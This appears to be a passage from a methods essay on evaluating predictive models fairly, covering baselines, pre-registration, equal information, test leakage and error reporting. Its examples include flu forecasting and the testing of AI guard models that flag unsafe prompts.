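| Baselines | Report the best trivial rule, a one-cue rule or other heuristic, a well-tuned small statistical model and the method now in use | The aftershock network beat only a weak physical measure |
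| Choice | Have someone other than the developer choose the baselines and publish them before the test | Researchers compare a model with a weaker version of itself |
| Information | Give every method the same facts about each case, available at the same time | A model looks good because it saw the market price, or bad because it lacked last week's flu figure |
| Test cases | Use a later period or a new source, and check for leakage | Complex models seemed to win at predicting civil wars |
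| Errors | Report misses and false alarms at the threshold in use, with a stated cost for each | Flagging every prompt got a higher F1 than most guard models |
| Uncertainty | Give an interval for the difference between the methods on the same cases | A lead of a few points on 92 pairs looks like skill |

The baselines have to be of different kinds because each shows something different. A trivial rule shows whether the score is misleading. A heuristic shows how well a person could do with a rule they can remember. Where the same places or people appear repeatedly, the heuristic should include each one's past rate. A small statistical model, such as a penalised regression, is usually the hardest of the three to beat. If a language model beats the heuristic but not the regression, it is no more accurate than a model that costs almost nothing to run.

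Publishing the baselines in advance keeps a critic from trying 20 simple rules on the test cases and reporting only the one that happened to score best. Developers should have to name the version of their system in advance for the same reason. The damped trend for flu is a fair baseline in this respect, because its one weight came from data that ended before the test began.

A word-count classifier can learn from the same labelled prompts as a language model, but it can't share the language model's pretraining, so it is hard to give the two equal information. This difference is acceptable because the comparison should partly measure the value of pretraining. Both methods do need the same evidence about each new case. If users normally have a further fact, such as a market price or last week's official figure, the evaluator should run both methods again with it.

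For a guard model, the baselines could be flagging everything, flagging nothing, a word-count classifier and the company's current guard. An outside evaluator would test the model and the baselines on prompts from sources that none had trained on, and compare how many unsafe prompts each missed at the same false-alarm rate. Real traffic may call for a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. Confirming that rate would take at least 30,000 harmless messages, because even a classifier that flagged none of them could have a true rate that high. Majhi and colleagues' test on new sources had 100 safe prompts, so flagging none of them would show only that the rate was below about 3%. The word-count classifier would take minutes to run. Most of the expense would be in collecting enough ordinary messages, which the company needs to test its guard model whether or not it reports a baseline.
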